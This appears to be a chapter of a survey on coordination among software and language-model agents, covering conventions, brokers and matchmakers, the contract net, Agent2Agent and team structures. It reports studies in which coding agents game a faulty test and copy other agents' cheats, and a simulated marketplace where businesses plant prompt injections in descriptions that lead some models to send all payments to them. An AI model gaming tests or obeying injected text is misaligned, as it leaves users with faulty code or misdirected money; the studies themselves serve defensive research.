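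They also prove that robots that meet at random will almost certainly reach a convention eventually and then never leave it. Whatever the robots are doing, some sequence of meetings leads to agreement. For example, two robots that agree might keep meeting each other until the rest have forgotten their past. One of the two could then convert the others one at a time, returning to its partner after each. Any one sequence like this is very unlikely, but its probability is never zero, so the robots will almost certainly agree given enough time.

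The proof allows for an extremely long wait before a convention forms. No rule based only on an agent's own experience can reliably produce one in fewer than about n log n meetings among n agents, because random pairing takes roughly that long to include everyone even once. In simulations of the corridor game, the highest cumulative reward rule came close to this limit if the robots remembered only recent meetings. Older memories slowed agreement because they recorded behaviour that other robots had since given up. In one test of 4,000 trials with 100 agents, more than 85% of the agents agreed within 800 meetings in 3,010 trials when they remembered everything, and in 3,298 trials when each agent cleared its memory every time it changed its choice.

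The same theorem covers a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better by cooperating but each is tempted not to. But in simulations of that game the rule was too slow for most practical purposes, so a proof that agents will eventually agree is a poor guide to how long they will take.

### Conventions among language models

Language models can reach conventions without being given such a rule. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters as a name, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the results of its last five turns and wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

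All four models tested reached agreement, three of them by round 15. Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from 26 letters. Larger groups needed about as many rounds as smaller ones.

Some letters became the convention much more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In a game with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, which is consistent with an even split, and their second choice was also close to even. By the third turn they favoured M, because they responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time, while one with the opposite history chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Agents therefore saw M more often, which made them more likely to choose it again. Testing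 a single agent before it had any history would not have revealed this bias.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always used the other name, to groups that had already agreed on one. The share of committed agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the name the group had agreed on. Experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents.

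In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg object that the models may only be repeating what was in their training data. When asked, most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that these answers always assumed a single partner. If every agent had stuck to the first name that worked, different pairs would have settled on different names and the group would never have agreed. Knowledge of the game also doesn't explain why M beats Q, or why committed agents can overturn a settled name.

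The reply is convincing on these points, but agreement itself needs no special explanation. Robots with no knowledge of game theory reach agreement by following a simple rule when matching is rewarded, and the agents were told they would get points for matching. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, criticise studies that build in such a reward, because those studies can't show what the models would care about without it.

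### Group size and who talks to whom

The larger a group of agents, the less chance affects which convention it adopts. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated groups using choice probabilities taken from four models. Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. A group could also reverse its members' individual preference. Individual Llama agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

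Whether these large groups still have a convention depends on the definition. Anagnou and Salge would say no, because they count a regularity as a norm only if repeated runs under similar conditions can lead to different results. Lewis requires only that the other word would also have been stable if the group had started with it. The difference matters to a designer who expects separate groups to develop different habits, since large groups built on one model may all develop the same habit.

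Conventions also depend on which agents can interact. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents on networks where each could interact only with its neighbours. Agreement took up to twelve times as long on the sparsest networks. For a few pairs of words, the network also changed the outcome. Large groups of GPT-4o agents settled on "she" over "he" when all agents could interact with each other, but usually on "he" when each agent had four neighbours. Llama groups never agreed on "young" or "old" when fully connected, but did agree on the sparse network.

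Committed agents were most effective in well-connected positions. On the most uneven network, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they held the least-connected positions. An owner who wants to protect a convention should therefore watch the well-connected agents.

Aiello and Baronchelli took part in all three of these experimental studies. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) offers some separate evidence on group size. In tests of three models in groups of 20 to 500, the majority's influence stayed about as strong or grew slightly in larger groups, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken.

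### When the shared habit is cheating

Agents can also pick up habits that harm the people who rely on them, whereas it matters little which letter wins a naming game. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Cheating meant making the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer it required.

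In one experiment, Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code that six neighbours wrote in the previous round. Each network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

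Some agents cheated before any neighbour had, so the planted cheater wasn't the only source of cheating. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when the record was empty. Team size alone doesn't explain the spread, because only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when they had no earlier work to look at.

Cheating spreads the way conventions do, as agents adjust to what they see others do, but it isn't a convention in Lewis's sense because an agent that cheats gains nothing from others cheating too. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that the conventions their robots reach give each robot at least the payoff it could have guaranteed itself, but not that those conventions benefit anybody else. In Vaid's tasks, cheating let an agent pass the tests but left the user with faulty code.

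The ban on cheating was also a social law. Every agent's instructions included it, and an agent could obey it by reporting the faulty test. Shoham and Tennenholtz left open how vulnerable a system would be if some agents broke its laws. In these networks, agents often broke the ban themselves after seeing another agent break it.

Agents copied other agents' cheats even after a reviewer had rejected them. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% of agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked the work instead, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that any visible cheat also shows them how to pass. The results fit both explanations, since agents copied rejected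 cheats but copied accepted ones far more often.

The habit of cheating didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But when single agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. This difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

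All the network agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, and the results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the figures don't show how often cheating spreads in ordinary work.

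Warnings helped most when they came early. In the networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds when the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, compared with 30% when they didn't. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did if the record already showed the cheat as accepted. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes tests hidden from the agents, and making sure that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted.

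## Brokers, matchmakers and bidding

A rule for choosing doors helps two robots that have already met, but Ana's agent also has to find a hotel in a city it knows nothing about, and it can't accept a commitment from a company it has never heard of. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) calls this the connection problem. Agents with work to hand out must find suitable idle agents, and idle agents must find work that suits them. *Federation of Agents* (Giusti, Werner and colleagues, 2025) puts the question for today's systems as "who can do what, at what cost, under which policy constraints?"

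Ana's agent could ask a third agent that keeps track of hotels, or it could announce what it needs and wait for offers. Either way, it avoids having to search, but other agents influence which hotels it considers.

### Facilitators

*Software Agents* (Genesereth and Ketchpel, 1994) explains why it is hard to make programs work together. Different people write them in different languages with different interfaces, and keep rewriting, adding and removing them. The paper's remedy starts with a common language in which a message means the same thing whichever agent receives it. Agents can use it to exchange facts, commands and small programs.

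Agents that share a language still need to find out whom to talk to. In a federated agent system, each agent tells a local facilitator what it can do and what it needs, and the facilitators pass requests among themselves until they find a match. *Facilitators and Mediators* lists the services facilitators provide, which include keeping a register of names, forwarding messages to a named service, and routing messages by their content. Content routing lets Ana's agent send a request for "a room on Thursday under £100" without addressing it to anyone.

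Ana's agent gives up much of its choice over which agents it deals with, and may never learn who else could have served it. The hotel's agent has more at stake, because it gets no customers if the only facilitator leaves it out. In the terms used for federated databases, both agents keep their execution autonomy, since the hotel can still turn down a booking, but they give up most of their communication autonomy. In return, Ana's agent doesn't need to know that one hotel has closed and another has changed its software. This trade-off is a good one inside one organisation, but more doubtful when the facilitator belongs to a company with interests of its own.

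### Who knows what

Facilitators are one kind of middle-agent, which connects agents that want a service with agents that provide it. *Middle-Agents for the Internet* (Decker, Sycara and Williamson, 1997) distinguishes several kinds by what each party knows at the start. A blackboard collects requests, a matchmaker collects advertisements, and a broker collects both. The table applies this classification to Ana's search for a room.

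| | Who knows what Ana wants | Who knows what the hotels offer | Who picks the hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blackboard** | Ana's agent, the blackboard and the hotels | Each hotel, for itself | Ana's agent, from the hotels that respond |
| **Matchmaker** | Ana's agent | The hotels, the matchmaker and Ana's agent | Ana's agent, from the list |
| **Broker** | Ana's agent and the broker | The hotels and the broker | The broker |

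Ana's agent can ask a matchmaker for every hotel near the station and keep her budget to itself. If it uses a broker, it has to tell the broker her budget, but no one else, and the broker can book the room without telling the hotel who wants it. Klusch and Sycara point out in *Brokering and Matchmaking for Coordination of Agent Societies* that the classification covers only what the parties know at first. A hotel that hosts Ana every month will learn what she likes.

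They also describe the order of messages. A matchmaker replies with a ranked list of providers, and Ana's agent then contacts one directly. A broker contacts the provider itself and passes the result back, so all the traffic runs through it. Ana's agent can therefore see a matchmaker's list before deciding that a £102 room next to the station is worth the extra £2, but it has to give a broker its limits beforehand. If it said "under £100", the broker will drop that room without reporting it.

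Either kind of middle-agent has to recognise that an advertisement fits a request. Klusch and Sycara give an example from InfoSleuth, an information system built by the research company MCC. One agent advertised that it held records of contaminated sites in Texas, organised by city, and another asked for sites in Austin. InfoSleuth could match them because both used terms from a shared vocabulary, which recorded what kind of thing a "site" or a "city" was. (InfoSleuth called the agents that did this "brokers", although they worked as matchmakers. The literature uses both words loosely.)

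For Decker and colleagues, an advertisement is also a commitment to serve. In the notation for social commitments, the hotel's would be

C(hotel, whoever asks, a request fits the advertisement, the hotel serves it).

The hotel has therefore given up some freedom before any customer appears. It can regain that freedom by withdrawing the advertisement when it is full, but a customer working from an old list may not know about the change.

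### How long requests take

A middle-agent also influences how evenly work is spread. Suppose a request arrives every P seconds on average, each takes D seconds of work, and N equally fast providers share them. Decker and colleagues give the average response time as

r = D / (1 − D/(PN)).

The fraction D/(PN) is the share of the time that each provider is busy. If requests arrive every 10 seconds and take 15 seconds of work, three providers are each busy half the time and respond in 30 seconds on average. Two providers are each busy three-quarters of the time and respond in 60 seconds, so losing one of three providers doubles the average response time. A single provider would have to be busy 150% of the time, so its queue would keep growing and the formula would not apply.

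The formula treats each provider as having its own queue, which is roughly what happens when requesters pick at random from a matchmaker's list. Some requesters then wait for a busy provider while another provider is idle. A broker can avoid this by keeping all requests in one queue and giving the next one to whichever provider is free first. The table compares the two arrangements, using queueing theory's usual assumptions about how irregularly requests arrive and how much they vary in length.

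| Providers | Separate queues | One shared queue |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | 30 seconds | 17 seconds |
| **2** | 60 seconds | 34 seconds |
| **1** | Overloaded | Overloaded |

Requesters that don't choose providers at random can do even worse, because they may all pick the first name on the list, or all go to the provider that was least busy a moment ago. Kumar and Cohen, in *Towards a Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent System Architecture*, credit Decker and colleagues with showing that brokers improve performance by balancing the load. The gain depends on the broker keeping up with requests. If it takes half a second to handle each one, it can pass on at most two a second, however many providers are waiting.

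### When the middle-agent fails

Decker and colleagues ran experiments comparing matchmakers and brokers on load, robustness and ability to cope with change. They found that systems with brokers were more vulnerable to certain failures but adapted faster when agents kept joining and leaving.

A simple model shows why both can be true. Let q be the share of time the middle-agent is down. Every request to a broker needs the broker, so a share q of them fail. An agent that uses a matchmaker can save the list and use it for k requests, so only about q/k of its requests fail for this reason. If q is 1% and k is 20, about one request in 2,000 fails with a matchmaker, compared with one in 100 with a broker.

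But a saved list goes out of date. If providers stay for m days on average and leave at random, the chance that a given provider on a list t days old has left is

1 − e^(−t/m).

If providers stay for 100 days on average, nearly one in ten of those on a ten-day-old list will have left. The agent can try the next name, so this usually delays the request rather than making it fail. The agent will also miss every provider that has joined since the list was made. A broker avoids both problems as long as providers tell it when they arrive and leave.

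A hybrid system has some of the advantages of both. Agents normally use a broker and fall back on a matchmaker if the broker doesn't answer. If each is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down only one time in 10,000. They won't fail independently if they run on the same machine. Providers also have to keep their advertisements up to date in two places, and Ana loses the broker's privacy whenever her agent has to contact the hotels directly.

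### Teams of brokers

Brokers can also stand in for one another. Usually, a system keeps a spare that copies everything the main broker does and takes over if it crashes, but the spare does no useful work in the meantime. Kumar and Cohen instead formed a team from the brokers that a large system already has, using the kind of joint commitment that Cohen had defined with Levesque. As long as an agent is registered with the team, the brokers are jointly committed to keeping it connected to one of them.

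Suppose Ana's agent is registered with broker 2 and the hotel's agent with broker 3. Recovery works like this:

1. When the hotel's agent registers, broker 3 sends its name and address to brokers 1 and 2.
2. Broker 3 crashes. The other two notice that they have lost contact with it, and both try to reach the hotel's agent.
3. The hotel's agent accepts whichever reaches it first, say broker 1, and refuses the other.
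4. Broker 1 tells broker 2, which stops trying.
5. Broker 1 asks the hotel's agent what it offers, and Ana's agent resends any request that was under way.

The scheme restores the connections but leaves it to the agents to make sure that a resent request doesn't book Ana a second room.

Kumar and Cohen tested the scheme by starting eight brokers and killing them one at a time. The system kept working as long as one broker was left. Requests under way when a broker failed took much longer than usual, though the delays got shorter as the team shrank. When no brokers were failing, they found no significant difference in response time with the teamwork code on or off, based on 100 requests for each number of brokers. The last remaining broker could also rebuild the team by asking another agent, on a different machine if possible, to start a new broker.

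All the tests ran on one computer disconnected from any network, so they didn't cover the case in which a broken link splits the brokers into two groups. Each group would treat the other as crashed and try to take over its agents.

Kumar and Cohen also tested the effect of letting a broker refuse requests. When a client sent a request every 200 milliseconds, it got its answer in 34.4 milliseconds on average. When it sent one every 17 milliseconds, about twice as fast as the system could answer, requests piled up in the broker's memory and the response time kept growing. When the broker could refuse new requests while the provider was busy, the response time for accepted requests returned to about its original level.

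This result is a problem for the idea that an advertisement is a commitment to serve. If an agent has to accept every request that fits its advertisement, one faulty or malicious client can stop it from serving anyone. An agent would do better to promise service only up to a stated load, which is more useful to the customer than a promise the agent can't keep.

### The contract net

In Smith's own solution to the connection problem, an agent that has a task announces it without going through a middle-agent, and agents that can do the task send bids. The agent with the task is called the manager and the one that gets it is called the contractor, but these are only roles. A contractor can split its task and announce the parts, becoming their manager, and an agent can be a manager for one task while it is a contractor for another.

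Suppose Ana's agent needs a driver to meet her at the airport.

| Message | Sender | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task announcement** | Manager | A short description of the task, who may bid, what a bid should include, and a deadline | Ana's agent asks drivers with space for two suitcases to reply by 14:00 with their location and price. |
| **Bid** | Possible contractor | The facts about itself that the manager asked for | A driver ten minutes from the airport offers to do it for £30. |
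| **Award** | Manager | The details needed to start work | Ana's agent sends the flight number and the hotel's address. |
| **Information** | Either | Whatever comes up during the work | Ana's agent reports that the flight is twenty minutes late. |
| **Report** | Contractor | A partial or final result | The driver's agent reports that Ana is in the car, and later that she has arrived. |
| **Termination** | Manager | An order to stop, which also covers any subcontracts | Ana's agent calls off the car because the airline has cancelled the flight. |

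The announcement is designed to reduce message traffic. A driver with a small car can tell from the second part that it shouldn't bid, and the third part lets bidders avoid describing everything they can do.

Smith calls the process mutual selection because each side chooses by its own standards. In the main example, a simulated network of sensors tracks vehicles over a large area. Some computers have sensors but little processing power, and others can process signals but have no sensors. A sensor should work for the nearest manager, since communication is easier over short distances, while a manager needs sensors of different types spread across its whole area. Each sensor therefore compares the announcements it has received and sends a bid to the nearest manager just before that manager's deadline. The manager then picks a good set of sensors from the bids. No single computer needs the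 criteria for both choices.

A manager also has to monitor its contractor, and can announce the task again if the contractor fails. Nguyen and colleagues later gave a similar duty to every agent that delegates work. Because any agent can be a manager, the system can still hand out work after any single failure.

### Where bidding fails

In Smith's system, bids are binding and an agent may have several outstanding at once, so it can win more work than it can do. A driver who bids for four jobs at the same hour, with an independent one-in-four chance of winning each, has a 26% chance of winning two or more and a 32% chance of winning none. Smith's agents put extra awards in a queue, which works for computations but not for a passenger waiting at an airport.

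Smith considers two ways to prevent this. Agents could be allowed to refuse awards, but then every award needs a reply, and the manager may have to go through several bidders before one accepts. Alternatively, each agent could be limited to one outstanding bid, but the driver would then have a three-in-four chance of waiting until the deadline for nothing and having to start again.

Sometimes nobody bids because all the suitable agents are busy, they prefer other work, or no agent meets the conditions. Announcing the task again makes sense in the first two cases but not in the third, and the manager can't tell which case it is from the lack of bids. Smith therefore lets a manager ask for an immediate reply of "busy", "low ranking" or "ineligible". If every driver replies "ineligible", Ana's agent should ask for space for one suitcase instead of two.

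When nearly all agents are busy, task announcements go unanswered and clog the network. Smith's solution is for agents to announce when they become free, so that managers with waiting tasks can offer them work. It makes sense to advertise whatever is scarce, which is tasks in a quiet period and free agents in a busy one. In Smith's simulation, each agent chose between the two methods based on how its own recent announcements had fared, a rule Smith called rudimentary. A manager that already knows the right agent can skip the bidding and offer it the task directly, in which case the agent may refuse.

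Bidding works less well when tasks depend on one another. Smith recommends the contract net for problems that divide into fairly independent parts. Ana's and Ben's agents could each run the bidding for a room correctly and get good offers, but for different nights. The agents have to agree on the day first or make their awards depend on each other, and then they face the problems of joint booking again.

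Smith also assumes that all the agents are working on the same problem, so a sensor gains nothing by misreporting its position. But a driver competing for Ana's £30 may well claim to be ten minutes away when the true figure is forty, and the protocol provides no way to detect this before she lands.

### Agent2Agent and directories

Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025 to let agents from different makers communicate directly. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its name, its web address, what it can do and how to log in. A client agent can fetch the card from a standard location on the provider's website, get it from its own developer in advance, or look it up in a directory. The two agents then exchange messages about a task, and the provider's agent can accept the task, ask for more information or reject it.

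The card serves as an advertisement, and a directory of cards serves as a matchmaker. The main advance since the 1990s is in how requests are matched to agents. InfoSleuth could match only agents that described themselves in its shared vocabulary. Giusti and colleagues have agents publish profiles of their capabilities, costs and limits that programs can search by meaning, so a request for "somewhere to sleep near the station" can find an agent that advertises hotel bookings.

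The protocol leaves most of the difficult questions to the parties, including who runs a directory, which agents get in and how the directory ranks them. A digital signature can show that a hotel published its card, but not that the hotel has the car park the card mentions. The card also isn't a commitment to serve in Decker and colleagues' sense, because the agent that published it may turn down any task. If the hotel accepts the task and then fails, what it owes Ana depends on what the two sides agreed separately. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion protocol for payment, which Google developed with more than sixty organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, and which relies on digitally signed "mandates".

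### How well agents choose among offers

A matchmaker leaves the choice to the requester, which helps only if the requester chooses well. Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated marketplace to test this. In its larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The customers' agents could search, send messages, receive proposals and pay, but they had to ask a business to learn its prices and facilities.

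Each purchase was scored as

customer's gain = value × fit − price.

The fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The value is twice the average price of what the customer wants. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas, which costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. The customer gains $12 if the agent pays $10 at a restaurant with music, but loses $8 if it pays $8 at one without.

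When each agent received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total. Results were worse when the agents had to search for themselves. The commercial models still did better than simply picking the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and asking about nothing else, so the conversations between agents were useful.

When Bansal and colleagues gave agents 100 search results instead of 3, the customers' total gain fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted them all, but this didn't improve its choices.

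Part of the explanation may be that agents tended to take the first proposal they received. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. Bansal and colleagues summarize this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, though for GPT-4.1 choosing contractors it was only 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3% for the third proposal). Taking the first good offer is sensible if the offers are all alike, and Smith's managers could do it too. It is harmful when a long list leads the agent to contact many unsuitable businesses, because the first to answer is then more likely to be a bad match. It also rewards businesses for buying faster computers rather than for improving what they sell.

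A marketplace could remove the reward for speed by holding all proposals until a deadline and delivering them together in random order. The order of the search results mattered much less. When three businesses were identical, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each position about equally often.

Businesses could also try to deceive the customers' agents through their descriptions. Some invented awards or reviews, and others claimed that nearby restaurants had given people food poisoning. The crudest method was prompt injection, in which the description includes text written to look like an instruction to the agent, such as an order to choose this restaurant regardless of the alternatives. Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models were often deceived, and prompt injection sometimes led them to send all their payments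 to the dishonest business.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose better. The businesses and customers were invented, and none of them learned from experience. In a real market, a customer's agent might remember which restaurant had lied to it, and a business would have time to find out which lies worked.

### Whom a broker serves

If agents choose badly from long lists, a broker that chooses for them looks more attractive. But a broker deals with both sides, and one side may wrongly believe the broker is working for it. Suppose two hotels suit Ana equally well, one at £80 and one at £95, and the more expensive one pays the broker a £10 commission. If the broker books the £95 room, it gains £10 and Ana loses £15. Her agent has no reason to complain, because the privacy that hides Ana's name from the hotels also prevents her agent from learning about the cheaper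 one.

The broker also learns a lot about its clients. Klusch and Sycara ask whether those clients can trust it not to resell their private data to other middle-agents or providers. They suggest certificates that tie each agent to a person responsible for it, and reputation systems that combine the experience of many clients. These measures help once somebody has noticed a problem, so they do little about a commission that no client can see.

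Ana's agent could ask the broker to commit to booking the cheapest room that meets her requirements. Like the shop in Singh's example that promises its oldest cello string, the broker could break its promise without the customer knowing. The promise becomes useful if her agent can sometimes check the broker's choice against a list from a matchmaker. The matchmaker that agents fall back on when a broker crashes can therefore also protect them from a dishonest broker. A team of brokers like Kumar and Cohen's wouldn't protect them in this way if one company owned the whole team. If the brokers had different owners, the team might even make matters worse, because every broker passes on its clients' names and addresses.

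Providers need protection too. A hotel that gets most of its guests through one broker can't easily leave, so the broker can raise its commission. A second broker helps hotels and customers, as long as hotels can advertise with both brokers and customers can switch without losing their records. Replacing the broker with a matchmaker only reduces the problem, because a customer's agent still can't choose a hotel that the matchmaker has left off its list.

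Detecting occasional steering takes many comparisons. If a broker steers one booking in ten towards a hotel that pays it, and comparing a steered booking always exposes the steering, an agent needs to compare 22 randomly chosen bookings for a 90% chance of catching it. Ana, who travels four times a year, would need more than five years. A company that books 22 rooms a day could do it in a day, and so could an auditor working for many travellers like Ana. The auditor would have to look like an ordinary customer, since a broker that recognised it could give it honest answers.

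## Dividing decisions among agents

A broker that chooses Ana's hotel makes a decision she or her agent could have kept. Any group of agents has to divide up such decisions. Someone sets the goal, someone plans how to reach it, someone may refuse part of the work, and someone must carry out what the others decided. For the trip, Ana and Ben set the goal and their agents plan. The airline may refuse to sell a seat, but must provide one once Ana has paid.

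When the agents have separate owners, no single controller can run the trip. But a designer who owns all the agents can give one agent every decision, let each agent decide for itself, or divide the decisions among them.

### The case against a single controller

A controller with complete information could prevent most collisions between agents. It would send the two robots through different doors and split the clients evenly between the servers. Jennings objected that keeping the controller informed would swamp the communication channels, and that everything would stop if the controller failed.

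If each agent reports once a minute and the controller needs two seconds to deal with a report, it can handle at most thirty agents. Adding more only makes the queue longer, however fast they work. A controller built on a language model can also run out of context, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* that such systems put every agent's result into the controller's context. If the context holds 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each result takes up 2,000, a hundred results fill it.

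A controller that is down 1% of the time stops every agent for that 1%. If twenty agents decide for themselves and each is down 1% of the time, the group loses the same share of its work on average, but it almost never stops completely.

Dividing control among agents creates problems of its own. *Reflections on the Nature of Multi-Agent Coordination and Its Implications* (Lesser, 1998) describes an early system, distributed Hearsay-II, in which three agents interpreted overlapping fragments of speech. When an agent sent out a tentative result that was wrong, the others would waste time following it up. Agents also repeated each other's work and sent results too late to help. Lesser traces these problems to the fact that agents saw the results others sent, but not what the others had already tried or planned to do next.

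Sharing all information among all agents would prevent this incoherence, but ten agents form 45 pairs that might need to communicate, and a hundred form 4,950. Lesser therefore accepts some incoherence where removing it would take more effort than it saves. If two agents duplicate a minute of work every hour, a two-minute hourly meeting to prevent it would take more time than it saves.

Lesser's design divides decisions by how long they last. An organisation layer makes general, long-term decisions. Small groups of agents coordinate within the limits set by those decisions, and each agent schedules its own tasks in detail. In a travel company, the organisation might put one agent in charge of flights, a group might choose Thursday for a trip, and the flight agent would decide which airline to ask first.

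### Partial global planning

Partial global planning, one of the methods that Jennings reinterpreted as commitments, is a middle course that Edmund Durfee and Lesser developed in the 1980s for a simulated network of sensors that tracked vehicles. It works as follows:

1. Each agent makes its own plan. It lists the main steps with a rough time for each, and works out the details of only the next few actions.
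2. It sends other agents a summary of the main steps.
3. An agent that receives summaries looks for plans that serve a larger goal, such as following one vehicle through neighbouring areas.
4. It combines them into a partial global plan, which covers only those agents and that goal. It reorders the steps to avoid duplicated work and produce useful results early, and specifies who will send which results to whom.
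5. Each agent adjusts its own plan to fit.
6. The agents compare their progress with the plan, and revise it when the difference is large enough to matter.

Suppose a vehicle has crossed five stretches of road. The north sensor covers stretches 1 to 3 and the south sensor covers 3 to 5. The north sensor's agent needs ten minutes to analyse each stretch. The south sensor is noisy, so its agent needs thirty minutes per stretch, or ten if it already has the vehicle's path through the next one.

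| | North agent | South agent | Track complete after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate plans** | 1, 2, 3 | 3 (slowly), then 4, 5 | 50 minutes |
| **Partial global plan** | 3, 2, 1 | Waits for the result on 3, then 4, 5 | 30 minutes |

The north agent does the same work in a different order and loses nothing by it. The south agent saves half an hour of analysis and can use the ten-minute wait for something else.

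Suppose the north agent falls behind. If the south agent stops waiting at minute 10 and does stretch 4 alone, it finishes at minute 50. If it waits for a result that is x minutes late, it finishes at minute 30 + x. It should therefore keep waiting unless the delay exceeds 20 minutes, and the north agent needn't report a delay of two minutes, because the report wouldn't change what the south agent does.

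The method does not specify who may rearrange the plans. Separate rules determine who sends summaries to whom and whose version of the plan takes precedence. One agent can plan for all of them, or each can build its own version from the summaries it receives. In the second case, agents may act for a while on plans that don't match. Durfee and Lesser accepted this because waiting for complete agreement would take longer than correcting the mismatches.

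Each agent gives up some control over the order of its work but keeps control over how to do it. Like the contract net, the method suits agents with a common goal because they have no reason to send misleading summaries.

### Choosing who decides for each goal

Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin's scheme for measuring an agent's share in a decision also served as a basis for changing that share while the system runs. Barber, Martin and their colleagues called this dynamic adaptive autonomy and named its three basic modes command-driven, consensus and locally autonomous (deciding alone).

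An agent can be in a different mode for each of its goals. Ana's agent might choose the travel day jointly with Ben's agent, choose the airline alone and follow orders on the budget. For each goal, the agents record which of them make the decision and which must carry it out. They need both records because a vote on the day is useless if the losing side can still book a different one.

Barber and colleagues tested the modes on simulated ships that had to choose radar frequencies without interfering with one another. No mode did best in every situation, and in later experiments agents that could switch modes outperformed agents that kept to one.

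A simplified version of the problem shows why the best mode changes. Four ships choose from ten frequencies. Local interference makes one frequency unusable for each ship, and only that ship knows which one. The ships succeed if they all end up on different, usable frequencies.

- In consensus, every ship must hear from the other three, which takes twelve messages. If all arrive, the ships can always find a solution.
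- Under command, one ship sends the other three their frequencies. This takes only three messages, but the commander doesn't know which frequencies are unusable for the others.
- Locally autonomous ships send nothing. Each picks one of its usable frequencies at random.

The table gives the chance of success, counting any lost message as a failure.

| Mode | 99% of messages arrive | 93% arrive | 80% arrive |
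|---|---|---|---|
| **Consensus** | **89%** | 42% | 7% |
| **Command-driven** | 71% | **59%** | 37% |
| **Locally autonomous** | 50% | 50% | **50%** |

Consensus makes the best use of local knowledge but needs the most communication. Command needs less, and independent choice needs none. If ships had time to resend lost messages, that would again favour consensus.

Switching modes is also a joint decision. When communication fails, the ships can't discuss which mode to use next, so they need a rule they agreed on beforehand, such as "if no order arrives within a minute, choose for yourself".

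### Five ways to organise language models

The same choice arises for teams of language models. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without checking them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts and checks the results.
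- In a decentralised team, all the agents exchange messages and debate until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its other agents can also message each other.

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, for a total of 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and computing budget, so a team's messages used up part of the budget that a single agent could devote entirely to the task. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and how much higher or lower two kinds of team scored relative to it.

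| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial analysis** | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| **Web research** | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| **Command-line work** | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| **Fixing software** | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| **Office tasks** | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| **Crafting in Minecraft** | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). Hybrid teams lost the least in Minecraft, but still scored 39% below the single agent.

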